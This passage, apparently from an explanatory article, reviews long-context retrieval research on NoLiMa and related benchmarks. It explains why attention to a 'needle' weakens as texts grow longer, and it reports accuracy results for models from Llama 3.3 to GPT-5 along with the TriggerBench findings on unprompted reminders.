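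weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens

A longer text adds more terms to the sum, so the weight of the needle falls even if its score stays the same. How much it falls depends on how far its score is above the rest. Suppose that every other token has a score of 0, and that the needle's key token has a score of 12 if it matches a question word and 8 if it is only associated with one. These invented numbers give the following weights:

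| Other tokens in the text | Matching word (score 12) | Associated word (score 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

In the short text, the model would probably find the needle with either word. In the long one, the matching word still gets most of the attention weight, while the associated word gets very little. This argument is simplified, because a real model computes attention many times in each layer and the other tokens don't all have the same score. But it explains how a model can have a base score near 100 and still fail at 32,000 tokens.

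In a longer text, the needle is usually also farther from the question, which could itself weaken the connection. To check this, Modarressi and colleagues placed needles within the last 2,000 tokens before the question and varied the length of the text before them. On one-step questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy depended mainly on the distance between needle and question. On two-step questions, longer texts lowered its accuracy even when the distance was the same. The number of competing tokens therefore seems to matter most when the connection is weak, as the attention account predicts.

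Modarressi and colleagues also found that models had more trouble when the needle began with the opera house and ended with Yuki than when it read "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House". Both versions contain nearly the same words, so word overlap cannot explain the difference. In a language model, a token's vector can include information only from that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for the opera house can include information about Yuki only if the name comes first.

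*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* provides some further support with a method that uses the question to adjust how a model represents token positions, which affects the attention scores. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Changing how positions are represented cannot teach a model where an opera house is, so the original model must have missed some needles that it had the knowledge to use. But even with the adjustment, accuracy fell by almost half between the two lengths, so most of the problem remained.

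### Results for newer models

An appendix to *NoLiMa* covers several models released in 2025. GPT-4.1 had 79.8% accuracy at 32,000 tokens, ten points better than GPT-4o and down from its own base score of 97.0%. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 90.1% to 24.5%, despite a claimed context length of one million tokens. Newer models with longer claimed contexts were not always better.

Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, with texts of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). The table shows how many of 16 questions each model answered correctly when it had to return only an answer.

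| Correct answers out of 16 | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1, one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one-step | 16 | 16 | 12 | too long |
| GPT-5, two-step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, two-step | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, two-step | 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
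| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-step | 14 | 13 | 6 | too long |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash found the needle for every one-step question despite the lack of shared words, even in texts about seven times as long as the longest in the original study. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes on two-step questions, but about as many in short texts as in long ones, so it had trouble making the connection rather than handling the length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the pattern from 2025. Its scores on both kinds of question fell as the texts got longer, and they fell more steeply on two-step questions.

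With only 16 questions per cell, a score of 13 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 93%. The questions are also very similar, since they use just four needles, two about a vegan and two about someone who is lactose intolerant, each placed at four positions in the same book. Diets may be easier or harder for models than the other subjects in NoLiMa, such as the places people have visited. Banerjee and colleagues also did not calculate base scores, so Gemini 3 Flash may have made some of its errors simply because it did not connect brandade with fish.

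The instructions also made a large difference. Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an answer and the lines supporting it with one that asked for brief reasoning and then an answer. Averaged over the models, the reasoning prompt was 8.5 points better on one-step questions and 27.2 points better on two-step questions. However, the first prompt told models to use only the text and to answer "NA" if it did not contain the answer, while the second said that an answer might have to be inferred. A model that followed the first prompt strictly would not use its knowledge of brandade. When the prompt asked for both reasoning and supporting lines, the advantage on two-step questions shrank to 12.3 points.

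A matching name in the question greatly helped Llama 3.3 70B, but naming the possible answers evidently does not remove the effect of length on newer models. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. All three became less accurate as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

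Models also do worse when nobody asks a question. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *TriggerBench* (2026), a user might mention early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and much later say "I've arrived." A good assistant would remind the user about the cello. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94% of such pairs of remarks share no content words.

When Zhang and colleagues asked direct questions, such as where the cello was, leading models answered about 98% correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Unprompted reminders were less reliable. As conversations grew from an average of 2,500 tokens to 40,000, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort fell from 98.2% to 92.6%, and GPT-4.1 from 73.4% to 51.2%.

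Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of shared words, because models did better in a category where the two remarks usually had words in common. But that category involves rules the user has stated, which may be easier to apply. A direct question also indicates that there is something to find, whereas giving a reminder requires the model to notice a risk. Some of GPT-5.2's success came from giving reminders too often. When the risk had already passed, it correctly gave no reminder in only 44% of conversations.

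No published study appears to have run NoLiMa on the strongest models available in December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-5 already answers nearly all of the questions that Banerjee and colleagues used, so measuring any remaining effect of missing word overlap in stronger models would probably require longer texts, weaker connections between the question and the fact, or more distractors.
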